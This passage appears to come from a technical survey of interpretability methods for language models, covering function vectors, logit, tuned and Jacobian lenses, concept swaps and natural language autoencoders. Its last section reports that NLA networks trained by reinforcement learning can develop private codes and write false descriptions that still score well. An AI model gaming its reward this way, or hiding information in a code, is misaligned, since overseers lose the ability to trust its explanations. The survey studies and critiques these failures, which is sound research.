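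The counts are also less lopsided than they look. The definition uses mean accuracy over eight templates, but the table seems to use the best template. For example, naming an object's category counts as steerable on base Llama even though its mean accuracy is only 0.085. The 0.880 for capitals is also the best of eight. Under the stated definition, Nadaf's published scores give 9 combinations that are steerable but not decodable and 8 that are decodable but not steerable, though 4 of those 8 only just pass the lens threshold.

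Later in the paper, Nadaf counts 14 steerable but undecodable combinations instead of 10, without explaining the change. The cause is almost certainly one task, rewriting a phrase with the opposite sentiment. In the table above, the lens passes this task if the activation leans towards the right sentiment, positive or negative. Random guessing would be right half the time, far above the 0.10 threshold. For the count of 14, Nadaf scores the task by its top ten tokens, like the others, and four models each gain one combination.

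Steering and the lens are also scored differently. A steered answer is correct if it appears anywhere in a short continuation, usually five tokens, whereas a lens reading is correct only if it shows the answer's first token in the very next position. When Nadaf ran the lens on base Llama after adding the capital vector, the lens still scored at most 0.078 at any later layer. At the last layer the lens is practically the model's own output, so it should show a capital that the model is about to write. Either the steered model usually writes something else first, or the scoring looks for the wrong variant of the token. When the answer is a first letter, as in three of the ten cases, any steered continuation that contains the letter may count as correct, even one that just repeats the input word.

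On Mistral, by contrast, adding the vector often makes the answer readable. On the instruction-tuned version, the lens score for object colours rises from 0.012 to 0.918. Nadaf suggests that function vectors write answer information into the residual stream in Mistral but redirect later computation in Llama and Gemma. That may be right, but the mismatch in scoring could also produce part of the difference between the models.

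### Stronger decoders on the same activations

Nadaf's tuned lens closed only one of the 14 gaps, the one for first letters on instruction-tuned Llama, where the score rose from 0.047 to 0.128. This lens only rescales and shifts each coordinate, so unlike the full tuned lens it can't rotate the activation. The restriction weakens the negative result, rather than strengthening it as Nadaf argues, because a weaker decoder is more likely to miss information that is there.

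For the other follow-up, Nadaf trained a probe, a small two-layer neural network, to predict the answer from the activation and tested it on new inputs. A probe can score well by learning which answers are common, so Nadaf trained a second one on randomly reassigned answers and required the real probe to score at least 0.05 higher.

The probe closed five of the ten gaps. It scored 0.396 for capitals on base Llama, against 0.125 for the control, and 0.912 for first letters on instruction-tuned Gemma, against 0.346. So in some cases the unsteered activation holds information about the answer that the logit lens does not recover.

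Nadaf calls the other five "invisible" to every decoder tried, but three of them are from the object-colour task. That task has only about eight colours, and the probe gets ten guesses. A probe that ignores the object and lists every colour will do very well, which is why the control scored even higher than the real probe. So the test couldn't have detected colour information even if it was there. The probe also failed on tasks that the plain lens handles easily. On Mistral's past-tense task, for example, the lens scored 1.000 and the probe 0.000.

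### An instruction with no word of its own

Nadaf's evidence is better on the direct test of a render, which is to decode the function vector itself. Vectors for past tense, plurals and English-Spanish translation steer with over 0.90 accuracy, yet their top tokens include fragments such as "deo", "aber" and "aday". Depending on the model, an average of 0.3% to 3.5% of a vector's top 50 tokens match any correct answer. This measure is strict, since a correct plural counts as a miss if it isn't in the test set, but no one would guess "past tense" from the fragments. These renders are false negatives, like the one for component B in the toy model.

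Todd and colleagues decoded their vectors into sensible words for most of their tasks, so the nonsense may depend on how the vectors are extracted. The heads they selected mostly attend to the answers in the examples, and could easily pick up the vocabulary of those answers. Nadaf's vectors come from whole activations, often at early layers, where the logit lens is least reliable. The two studies also used different models.

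Nadaf interprets a function vector as encoding an instruction, such as "give the capital", while the rest of the network produces the answer. Part of this follows from the set-up, since the same vector produces "Paris" for France and "Tokyo" for Japan and so can't contain either answer. At best, its word list could show the kind of answer wanted or the name of the task, and a task like translating into French has no one-token name.

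Todd and colleagues also found that the effect drops sharply when they add the vector in late layers. This suggests that the vector acts as an instruction that later layers carry out, because a vector that merely promoted certain words should still work when added late. They could also do arithmetic with some of the vectors. They took the vector for naming the capital of the first country in a list, added the one for copying the last item and subtracted the one for copying the first item. The result named the capital of the last country 60% of the time, compared with 32% when the model saw ten examples of that task. The same method reached only 7% accuracy for antonyms.

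The evidence that function vectors encode something like an instruction is weaker for capitals than for other tasks. With a vector rebuilt from the top 100 tokens, the model still got 58.1% of capitals right, so the original vector may work largely by making the names of capitals more likely. For antonyms, capitalisation and translation, the rebuilt vectors did about as badly as no vector, so the original vectors more plausibly encode something like an instruction.

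### Function vectors on other models

A nonsensical word list is a false negative only if the vector steers the model, and often it doesn't. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families. For function vectors, they used 11 tasks and compared each model's steered accuracy with its accuracy when given five examples. With settings close to the original ones, the vectors reached 90% of the five-example accuracy in only 20% of model-task combinations. Searching over the number of attention heads and the strength of the vector raised this to 52%.

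The idea that a few heads carry the task also failed in some cases. On Mistral-7B-v0.3, the capital vector had no effect until it included 128 heads, an eighth of the total, and it kept improving up to 512, half of them. Da Silva and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' architectures and found no clear pattern. Nadaf tested six models of similar size from three families, so the proportions in that study may not hold for other models.

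One of the other methods, DoLa, is built on the logit lens. It is meant to make answers more factual by favouring tokens whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last. On a test of truthful answers, it raised Llama 1 7B's score from 0.26 to 0.32, left Llama 3 8B's at 0.32, and lowered Qwen 2 72B's from 0.44 to 0.39. In several of the models, correct and incorrect answers become readable at the same layer, so comparing layers doesn't help tell them apart.

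### SAE features that read one concept and write another

A function vector's word list can miss what the vector does, and an SAE feature's word list may describe what activates the feature rather than what the feature does. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) had a language model describe features from three kinds of evidence: the texts that activate the feature most, the tokens that the logit lens gives for its direction, and the tokens whose scores change most when the researchers turn the feature up.

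They tested each description in two ways. To test it against inputs, they had another model write sentences that should or shouldn't activate the feature, then checked whether the first group activated it more. To test it against outputs, they amplified the feature and, separately, two random ones, then asked a judge model which of the three resulting sets of text fitted the description.

Descriptions from activating texts were generally better on the input test and worse on the output test, often by 15 to 30 percentage points. For features in the residual stream of Gemma-2 2B, the judge picked the right text for 49.2% of the descriptions from activating texts and 56.5% of those from the logit lens. Guessing would give 33.3%. Combining both kinds of evidence generally worked best on both tests.

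The researchers also compared the input and output descriptions by hand for 100 features whose descriptions had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of the features and had no clear relation for 13%. For the rest, one was broader than the other or the two complemented each other. For example, one feature is active on text about business competition and promotes words about war, a combination that makes sense in phrases such as "trade war" or "bidding war".

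Output-side word lists could also help find inputs that activate a feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took features that no text in a large dataset had activated and built prompts from their decoded tokens. These prompts activated 62% of such features in the residual stream, but only 9.1% of those in MLP layers.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives each feature two scores based on its top 20 logit-lens tokens. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that appear in that list. The output score measures how likely the model is to produce a token from the list when the feature is turned up. In a sample of 100 features per layer from Gemma-2 2B and 9B, few features scored high on both. Input scores were high in the first half of the network, output scores were high in the last third, and both were low in between.

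Two of their examples have equally clear word lists. A feature in layer 8 decodes to variants of "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Turning it up strongly makes the model write "school school school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 decodes to variants of "hair", with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Turning it up moderately makes the model write about a girl with messy hair. The layer 8 feature detects the words in its list, while the layer 22 feature promotes them, and the lists alone don't show this difference.

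Arad and colleagues then dropped features with low output scores. The average number of listed tokens in a short steered text rose from about 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4, while dropping random features made no significant difference. Some of this increase is expected, because the output score and the success measure are both based on the same tokens. Still, *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) supports the general point, finding across several methods and tasks that choosing the features whose activity correlates best with a behaviour doesn't give the best steering.

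Arad and colleagues also ran a more independent test on AxBench, a separate steering benchmark. They report a two- to threefold improvement over the benchmark's published SAE results. At layer 20 of Gemma-2 9B, the score rose from 0.191 to 0.546. But their set-up scored 0.293 without any filtering, so filtering by output score accounts for only part of the gain. At layer 31, filtering raised the score from 0.387 to 0.470. Simply asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07.

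## Correcting the readout for later layers with the Jacobian lens

Function vectors and early SAE features decode badly partly because the logit lens skips the later layers that act on them. Query Lens accounts for those layers for one particular input. The Jacobian lens accounts for them across all inputs, using one matrix per layer that is computed once by averaging over many texts. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) introduced the method and tested it mainly on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

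### From a small change to a list of words

Take an activation h_ℓ at layer ℓ and position t, and add a small vector δ to it. The remaining layers pass the change on to the final vector at the same position, and attention carries it to later positions as well. As long as δ is small, the change in the final vector at position t′ is roughly the Jacobian times δ:

change in h_final,t′ ≈ (∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t) · δ

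The Jacobian differs from text to text, because the attention weights and the active neurons differ. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average it over all starting positions t, all positions t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each:

J_ℓ = average over t, t′ ≥ t and texts of (∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t)

The lens multiplies an activation by J_ℓ and decodes the result with the model's own final normalisation and unembedding:

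JacobianLens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · Norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens. Each row of W_U J_ℓ is the direction for one vocabulary token, and an activation scores high on a token if it points along that token's direction.

The tuned lens also multiplies the activation by a matrix, but it fits that matrix to the model's final predictions. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* (2026), written at Anthropic's request, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda explains that a fitted matrix picks up everything that tends to accompany a concept by the final layer, while the derivative used in the Jacobian lens measures only what the model would become more likely to say if the concept were slightly stronger.

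Averaging the Jacobian over texts also affects which word the lens ranks first. Suppose a direction for "France" adds 1 to the score for "France" in every text, and adds 3 to the score for "Paris" in the one text out of twenty that asks for a capital. The Jacobian for that text alone would rank "Paris" first. The average adds 1 to "France" and 0.15 to "Paris", so the lens ranks the concept above the answer that the model is about to derive from it.

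### Components A and B again

On the toy model, the Jacobian lens gives the same correct readings as Query Lens: nothing for component A, and "dog" with a score of 3 for component B. Averaging doesn't distort the readings here because the later layer does the same thing in every context.

Now suppose the later layer adds 3·h3 to the "dog" score in half of all contexts and subtracts it in the other half. The two effects average to zero, so B again decodes to nothing, yet removing B would change the "dog" score by 3 in every context. Averaging over more texts wouldn't help, because the effects cancel in the average itself. A direction that means something like "reverse what follows" could easily behave this way.

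Averaging can also cause false positives. If B raises "dog" by 6 in half of contexts and has no effect in the rest, the lens gives it a score of 3 even on inputs where B does nothing. The lens shows a component's average effect, which can differ from its effect on a particular input.

### How it compares with the other lenses

Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts on which the model has to work out a known word that does not appear in the prompt and is not the next token. The sets cover multi-step facts, association, translation, order of operations in arithmetic, rhyme and typing errors. For each prompt they chose one position and checked how high each lens ranked the word at its best layer.

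The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets. It beat the logit lens by a modest margin on multi-step facts and association, and by a larger one on the other four. The tuned lens came last, and it recovered almost nothing on association and rhyme. In those two sets, the chosen position is a full stop or a line break, where the next token gives little information about the hidden word.

To answer "red" to one prompt, the model must first identify Mars. The Jacobian lens gives "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also gives "Mars" and "red", but below layer 58 (the paper numbers layers as percentages of the model's depth) it gives fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens gives "red" from layer 38 onwards.

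The order reverses when the lenses are scored on predicting the model's next token. The tuned lens is the best of the three at every layer, and the Jacobian lens is worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues call this a strength, because the lens isn't meant to predict the output. That is reasonable, but it leaves the lens without a simple automatic score. The evidence for it has to come from prompts where researchers already know what the model should be computing, and the lens's developers wrote the prompts used here.

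### Noise in the first third of the layers

In roughly the first third of the network, the Jacobian lens produces noise. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers hold nothing that the model could put into words or whether the lens can't decode them.

One of their experiments suggests that the model itself changes at about that depth. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit [country]", they replaced the country's input vector with a mixture of two countries' vectors in varying proportions. They then measured how close each activation was to the activations for the two unmixed countries, without using any lens. In early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the proportions. From about layer 38, where the lens starts to give readable words, it jumped from close to one country's activation to close to the other's when the proportions crossed a threshold.

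There is also evidence that the lens is at fault. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, study what the averaged Jacobian computes. Let f(h) be the average of the final vectors from this position onwards, as a function of the activation h. If activations follow a Gaussian distribution, then

average Jacobian of f = Cov(f(h), h) · Cov(h)⁻¹

The right-hand side is the slope of the best linear prediction of f(h) from h. In practice there are two errors, one because f is curved and the other because activations aren't Gaussian. On the open model Qwen3-8B, both errors grow with the layer's distance from the output, which would explain the noise in early layers.

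The formula is less informative about what the lens reads than it seems, because the final vectors also depend on activations at other positions, which are correlated with h. Gurnee and colleagues mention this problem in a similar derivation. If the formula did hold exactly, the lens would amount to a linear regression, and Nanda's argument for preferring derivatives to fitted maps would be much weaker.

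The R-lens, a newer variant that Camila Blank, Agam Bhatia and Nanda published in August 2026, is meant to give more faithful readings in early layers. In tests described below, it finds concepts that the Jacobian lens misses.

### Swapping one concept for another

The token directions can also change what the model computes. To swap "spider" for "ant", Gurnee and colleagues measure how much of each direction an activation contains and exchange the two amounts. If the directions are at right angles and the activation has 5 of "spider" and 1 of "ant", it ends up with 1 and 5. In general, let V be the matrix whose columns are the two directions, V⁺ its pseudoinverse, and c = V⁺h the two amounts. The new activation is

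h_new = h + V · (swapped c − c)

The swap leaves everything outside the plane of the two directions unchanged. The researchers make it at every token position over a band of layers, then let the model continue.

The model normally completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". Replacing "spider" with "ant" changes the answer to "6". Across 50 such two-step factual prompts, with the replacement chosen at random from the same category, the answer that fits the replacement ranked first in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

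This is much better evidence than a readable list. Each lens direction is constructed so that it tends to make the model output its token. Swapping "soccer" for "rugby" just before the model names a sport, and getting "rugby", therefore confirms little beyond the definition. But the definition doesn't imply that adding "ant" will produce "6". Later layers have to take the concept as an input and look up its number of legs. "Spider" is also in neither the prompt nor the answer, so the lens readout can't be a copy of the input or an early version of the output.

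On Sonnet 4.5, swapping intermediate concepts took effect earlier than swapping the answers themselves, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This counts against the objection that the "spider" direction might contain a little of "8", so that swapping it changes the answer directly. If it did, both swaps should start to work at the same depth. The result also counts against a possibility Nanda considers, that the model adds a general "Frenchness" to "is a capital city" and gets "Paris" without using France as an intermediate step.

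In the rhyme experiment's single example, the model continues "The soldier marched into the night," with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The lens already shows "fight" at the start of the second line. Swapping it for "light" changes the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the planned rhyme also affects the word before it.

The researchers tested arithmetic with the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". On Opus 4.5, the lens shows 21, then 42, then 49 in progressively later layers. To check this order without the lens, they averaged activations over many prompts that shared an intermediate value, then added the difference between two such averages to the model's activations. Changing 21 this way altered the answer at around layer 71, changing 42 did so at around layer 79, and changing 49 did so only in the last few layers.

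When Sonnet 4.5 was calculating (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, lens swaps separately replaced two intermediate results with 63. Replacing 42 led to the answer 70 (63 + 7), and replacing 21 led to 133 (63 × 2 + 7). If the direction for 63 only promoted certain output tokens, it would have promoted the same ones both times. The first addition seems to happen where the lens can't detect it, since swapping the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect.

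Swaps work much better for some concepts than for others. In another test, the researchers replaced the subject of simple questions, such as "France" in questions about its capital, language and continent. Overall, 76 of 192 swaps gave the predicted answer, and 101 did at double strength. Swaps between countries succeeded in 42 of 48 cases, but swaps between number words failed in all 48 at normal strength. Failures were most common where the original concept had only a weak lens reading. The model may process small numbers in some other way, or represent them in directions that don't match the number tokens.

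### A check with independently derived concept vectors

The swaps so far use the lens's own directions, but the model might have other, more important directions for the same concept. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues built a vector for each intermediate concept without the lens. They averaged activations over prompts that imply the concept in different ways, then subtracted the average over all the concepts.

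They then split each vector in two. One part is the best approximation by a sum of 25 lens directions, which typically accounts for 10–15% of the vector's variance. The other part is the remainder. They swapped each part separately on 90 two-step prompts:

| What they swapped | Predicted answer came top |
|---|---|
| Lens directions for the two concepts | 60% |
| Lens-readable part of the independent vectors | 61% |
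| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's lens coordinates held at their normal values | 6% |

The small readable part has most of the effect. The last row suggests that even the remainder works mostly by making later layers write the concept into lens directions. The lens is therefore unlikely to have found only an artificial way to steer the model. However, it describes little of an activation, since most of the variance lies outside the readable part and even the best swap failed in about 40% of trials.

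### Words that are readable but unused, and the reverse

The lens can show the same word across several tasks even when only some of them depend on it. Gurnee and colleagues took eight passages whose language is obvious but never named, and gave the model four kinds of task. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all four. When they swapped it for "French" in the question, the model said the passage was in French, and it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it still detected when a French sentence interrupted the text.

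So "Spanish" is an accurate reading in all four cases, but the answer depends on it in only two. However, the researchers made the swap only on the question's tokens, so the model could still have taken the language from the passage when it continued the text.

A second experiment produced a false negative. The model had to continue text of a fixed line width, putting line breaks in the right places, which requires keeping track of the width. No numbers appeared in the lens, and replacing every count in the forties with one in the sixties, at every position, did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the width of the same text, the model output "46", numbers appeared in the lens, and the same swap changed the output to "65". Results were similar across eleven passages. The model therefore encoded the width in both cases, but in a form that the lens shows only when the model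 has to report the width or reason with it.

Most individual components also give no clear reading. Among SAE features decoded with the Jacobian lens, at most about 15% in any layer had sharply peaked word lists, excluding features that simply promote the next token. For instance, a feature for the loop variable in a countdown loop decodes to words unrelated to loops.

### Where the measured gain comes from

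Most of the Jacobian lens's measured improvement over the logit lens comes from counting effects on later tokens. Nanda points out that correcting for later layers, as in the toy example, accounts for the smaller part. Gurnee and colleagues tested versions that count effects only at the current position, and these did only slightly better than the logit lens.

In Nanda's example, "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model already retrieves basketball, Chicago and other facts at "Jordan", before the later words determine which of them it will need. "Basketball" is unlikely to come right after "Jordan", so the logit lens is unlikely to show it there, but it is a likely word later on. The toy model has only one position, so it leaves out this effect of later positions. Gurnee and colleagues report that the current-position versions still decode earlier layers better than the logit lens does,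 and Nanda notes that a test based on the best layer would miss much of that advantage.

Yan and colleagues looked at which pairs of positions contribute to the average. A few pairs dominate. Some link a position to itself or its neighbours, and others involve a few positions that affect, or depend on, many others. The researchers rebuilt the lens for Qwen3-8B from selected pairs and counted the combinations of layer and position at which the right intermediate concept was in the top ten:

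| Pairs of positions kept | Average count over six tasks |
|---|---|
| All | 18.7 |
| Strongest 20% | 22.1 |
| Strongest 10% | 22.0 |
| Strongest 1% | 16.5 |
| Same position only | 17.1 |
| Different positions only | 15.0 |

Dropping the weaker pairs helps on average, mainly on translation, arithmetic and typing errors, but not on multi-step facts. A weakness of the count is that a lens would also score higher if it showed the concept where the model wasn't using it.

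Nanda expects the lens to miss some important concepts and to produce many false positives. Some concepts have no single token, the average Jacobian is noisy, and a concept that passes between just two circuits may not use the shared direction. Gurnee and colleagues add that some readings make no sense to them and that they haven't measured how often this happens. Even a sensible list, such as "spider", "legs" and "eight", doesn't show how the concepts relate to each other. Nanda recommends using the lens to suggest hypotheses and other methods to confirm them.

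### Concepts longer than one token

The Jacobian lens has one direction per token, so "photosynthesis" can only appear as a fragment such as "phot". Gurnee and colleagues propose a template lens for longer words. For each of about 12,700 words, they average the model's activations at the end of passages that the word would naturally complete. Using these vectors to swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven changed the model's answer for the nationality of Swan Lake's composer from "Russian" to "German". The template lens can only find words on its list, and like the tuned lens, it sometimes skips ahead to the answer.

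Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, avoid the fixed list with a method called Concept Lens:

1. They take promising first tokens from the Jacobian lens, such as "black", and have the model complete each one in the light of the prompt, for example as "black hole".
2. They put each candidate into a fixed text that tells the model to remember the concept and then states that Paris is the capital of France. The activations on that unrelated sentence supply a vector for the candidate.
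3. They rank the candidates by how well their vectors match the original activation.

The researchers tested the method on 2,400 prompts and five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The right concept reached the top ten at some layer in 36.6% of cases with the Jacobian lens, 54.5% with the R-lens and 21.7% with the template lens. Most failures came from the first step, which picks the candidate concepts. When the researchers added the right concept to the candidates, the Jacobian lens version ranked it in the top ten in 80.2–98.8% of cases, depending on the model, while random rankings almost never did.

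The proposed names come partly from the prompt, which could make them look more convincing than they should. Given the prompt and the correct first token, the models completed the concept correctly 89.9% of the time without any information from the activation. Only the ranking step connects a name to the activation, so successful swaps with the same vectors are important additional evidence. With the Jacobian lens, replacing one concept with another brought the corresponding answer into the top ten in 27.6–60.2% of trials, compared with 1.7–4.8% for random directions of the same size. This criterion is easier to meet than that of Gurnee and colleagues, who required the answer to rank first.

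A larger vocabulary can also help. Qwen's vocabulary includes single Chinese tokens for whole phrases such as "what does it mean". Nanda's team found these tokens in the lens readout for ambiguous sentences, including puns and lines of verse. Steering against them made the model less likely to recognise a pun, though removing them had little effect. The team describes the finding as preliminary.

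### Results on other models

Nanda's team repeated the main experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, with a lens fitted on 25 texts. The results for translation and typing errors replicated well. Scores on association were poor, but Nanda counts it as a success because relevant words ranked far above others. The rhyme and arithmetic results failed to replicate. The swaps worked on multi-step facts, but swapping the answer was always at least as effective as swapping the intermediate concept, so a direct effect of the intermediate swap on the answer can't be ruled out.

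Nanda suspects that the factual questions were too easy, and that the other failures come from mistakes in the replication or from using a weaker model. The review still concludes that the core claims hold. That seems fair for the general usefulness of the lens, but the replication doesn't reproduce the evidence that the model uses intermediate concepts before it has computed the answer.

A replication on GPT-2 compared how high the Jacobian lens and the logit lens ranked the model's own next token on 60 prompts. The Jacobian lens did better on 0 of 11 layers in GPT-2 Small and 1 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium, where the two differed by a single rank. This agrees with Gurnee and colleagues, who also found the Jacobian lens worst on this test.

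A second test used the next five tokens, which is closer to the lens's purpose, but the Jacobian lens did worse there too. However, most tokens in ordinary text are common words and punctuation, which a lens meant to show "Mars" should not be expected to favour. Such scores can also easily mislead. In a further run, keeping only the largest 1% of the Jacobian's entries made the lens score better on 7 of 11 layers, but its output was filler, with only nine different top tokens across all 60 prompts. None of these tests measured whether the lens finds a concept that the model uses without outputting it, but they do suggest that the Jacobian lens is a poor choice for following a small model's predictions.

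Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, tested how well the Jacobian lens recovers intermediate concepts in several other models. On Pythia-2.8B, a transformer, it did better than the logit and tuned lenses. On Nemotron 3.5, which mixes attention with other kinds of layers, it beat the logit lens on only one of six sets of prompts.

Mamba models carry information forward in a recurrent state instead of using attention. A Jacobian lens fitted to that state revealed concepts missing from the residual stream. For example, one prompt is about the northern border of the U.S. state where the Space Needle stands. In Mamba-2, "Seattle" stayed at the top of the recurrent state's readout from the word "Needle" to the end of the prompt, but dropped out of the residual stream's top 100 in between.

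Reading concepts was much easier than swapping them to change a model's answer. Swaps produced the requested answer to two-step questions in only 5 to 15 of 90 trials on these models. Wang and Reid quote 47 of 90 for Qwen 3.6 27B, from earlier work with a slightly different edit. Part of the reason is that the models often couldn't answer the original questions. Pythia got 19 of the 90 right, and Mamba-2 got 25.

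A modified edit that always pushes towards the new concept was very effective at making models output it. On Mamba-2, the new concept reached the top five in 333 of 335 trials, up from 114 with the ordinary swap. But on two-step questions, the models often just named the concept instead of using it to reach the answer. For example, when asked for a first name after an edit from Einstein to Newton, they tended to output "Newton" rather than "Isaac".

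## Natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in sentences

A lens gives a list of words, and the reader has to work out how they fit together. A second language model used as the decoder can describe an activation in whole sentences. Sentences are easier to read than word lists but harder to trust, because the second model can draw on its own training to write something sensible about almost any vector.

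### Asking a language model about an activation

Patchscopes, the simplest method of this kind, needs no training. A researcher copies an activation into a new prompt, such as "The name of the city is", and lets the model continue. Google PAIR explains that the method relies on a language model's ability to put its internal vectors into words.

LatentQA does train the model, using activations paired with questions whose answers the researchers already know, for instance about the personality that a chatbot's instructions gave it. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) broadened the training to about a million examples, some of which ask yes-or-no questions about ordinary texts or have the model predict the words just before or after an activation. They call the resulting models activation oracles. A researcher can give an oracle three activations from a film review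 and ask, "Is this a positive sentiment?"

Anthropic published the natural language autoencoder (NLA) in May 2026. Unlike an oracle, it describes activations without researchers having to think of questions, and its training doesn't require known answers.

### From an activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build an NLA from two copies of the model they want to study, the target model. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a word's input vector and writes four or five short passages about it. The other copy, the reconstructor, reads the passages without seeing the activation and tries to produce the same vector. Training has two stages:

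1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text that stop at a random point, and writes down what a language model would probably be "thinking about" there. The researchers train the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries.
2. The verbalizer then describes new activations without any summaries to copy. Reinforcement learning makes a description more likely if it leads to a better reconstruction, with a penalty for drifting too far from the style of the first stage. The reconstructor keeps training on the new descriptions.

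The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average squared distance from activation to reconstruction) / (average squared distance from activation to the mean activation)

Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) from a text about chess and (0, 1) from a text about cooking. Their mean is (0.5, 0.5), and the squared distance from each activation to the mean is 0.5. If the reconstructor returns (0.7, 0.3) for chess and (0.3, 0.7) for cooking, each squared error is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18, so the FVE is 1 − 0.18/0.5 = 0.64. The FVE would be 0 if the reconstructor always returned the mean, and 1 if it reproduced both activations exactly.

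Anthropic's NLAs typically had an FVE of 0.3–0.4 after the first stage and 0.6–0.8 by the end. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, the second stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs.

The descriptions contain both accurate and invented claims. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," descriptions from the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly mention a rhyme on "rabbit", the word the model then uses to end the couplet. They also mention a heading, "Foolish poetry!", that is not in the prompt. For this NLA, the input text supports about 64% of claims about themes, but only 28% of claims about named people and things and 24% of claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read descriptions for their themes, and put more trust in claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens, because these are more likely to be true.

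### Why good reconstruction doesn't make the sentences true

The reward depends only on the distance between two vectors. In the example above, the verbalizer could write "cooking" for the chess text and "chess" for the cooking text. If the reconstructor learned the same swap, it would return the same vectors, and the FVE would still be 0.64 even though every description would be false.

The two networks can therefore share a code. In some early runs without the first training stage, the descriptions became garbled while the FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for codes in the finished NLAs by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their passages and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor doesn't depend much on exact wording. But this test can't detect a swap like the one between chess and cooking, because translation would preserve it.

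In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that reconstructing an activation from a text shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the activation. A library shelf mark similarly identifies a book without describing its contents.

An experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, tested how much false text an NLA can produce and still score well. The researchers trained two NLAs the same way, except that for one they told Claude to make every statement in the first-stage summaries false. Claude Opus 4.8 judged how many of the NLAs' claims were plausible, meaning true of the input text.

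| | Normal summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the first stage | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the first stage | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from false summaries ended with nearly the same fraction of variance explained (FVE) as the normal NLA, although 99.3% of its claims were still implausible. Reinforcement learning also made the normal NLA less truthful.

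This doesn't prove that the networks developed a code. Even when told to lie, Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An NLA trained only on the final passage of each summary, which describes that last word, reached an FVE of 0.67, so a few true words may account for most of the FVE. Alternatively, the false statements may vary with the topic in a way that the reconstructor can learn. Under either explanation, a high FVE is poor evidence that any particular sentence is true.

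Training removes text that does not help reconstruction. The researchers included in every summary a statement that Carthage must be destroyed, and it disappeared from the descriptions within the first 12% of reinforcement learning. The statement was the same for every activation, so it took up space without helping the reconstructor. Training can leave in false statements that vary with the activation, because these can help reconstruction.

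### Checking one claim at a time

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, audited the NLA that Anthropic released for Qwen2.5-7B by replacing one claim at a time with a false alternative and measuring whether the reconstruction got worse. It got worse for only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims (1.6% to 4.2%, depending on the threshold). The reconstructions were good overall. They stayed good when Dingeto paraphrased the descriptions but became much worse when he masked the content words, so they evidently depend on the gist of a description.

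The 2% is a lower bound, because in a control the method detected a topic known to be encoded in the activation only 28% of the time. Dingeto also found that a probe recovers specific facts from these activations about a third as accurately as it recovers the gist. Many of the specifics are probably missing from the activation, and the verbalizer fills them in.

Dingeto then trained small NLAs on stories and marketplace scenes generated from templates, where the truth of every claim is known. In all five runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, meaning false wording that the reconstruction depended on. Replacing the reconstructor with one trained separately exposed the codes. Among the kinds of claim that carried them, the share of claims that affected the reconstruction dropped from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, while true claims kept their effect. Because this was a toy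 setting, the results show that the training method can produce private codes, but not how often it does so in large NLAs.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, September 2026) checked all four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. One judge model compared each claim in a description with the input text. Another saw only the description and had to identify properties of the text, such as its topic or tense, and pick its true continuation from ten candidates.

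| Target model | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Properties identified | Continuation identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 79.4% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 84.7% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 85.7% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 82.7% | 99.0% |

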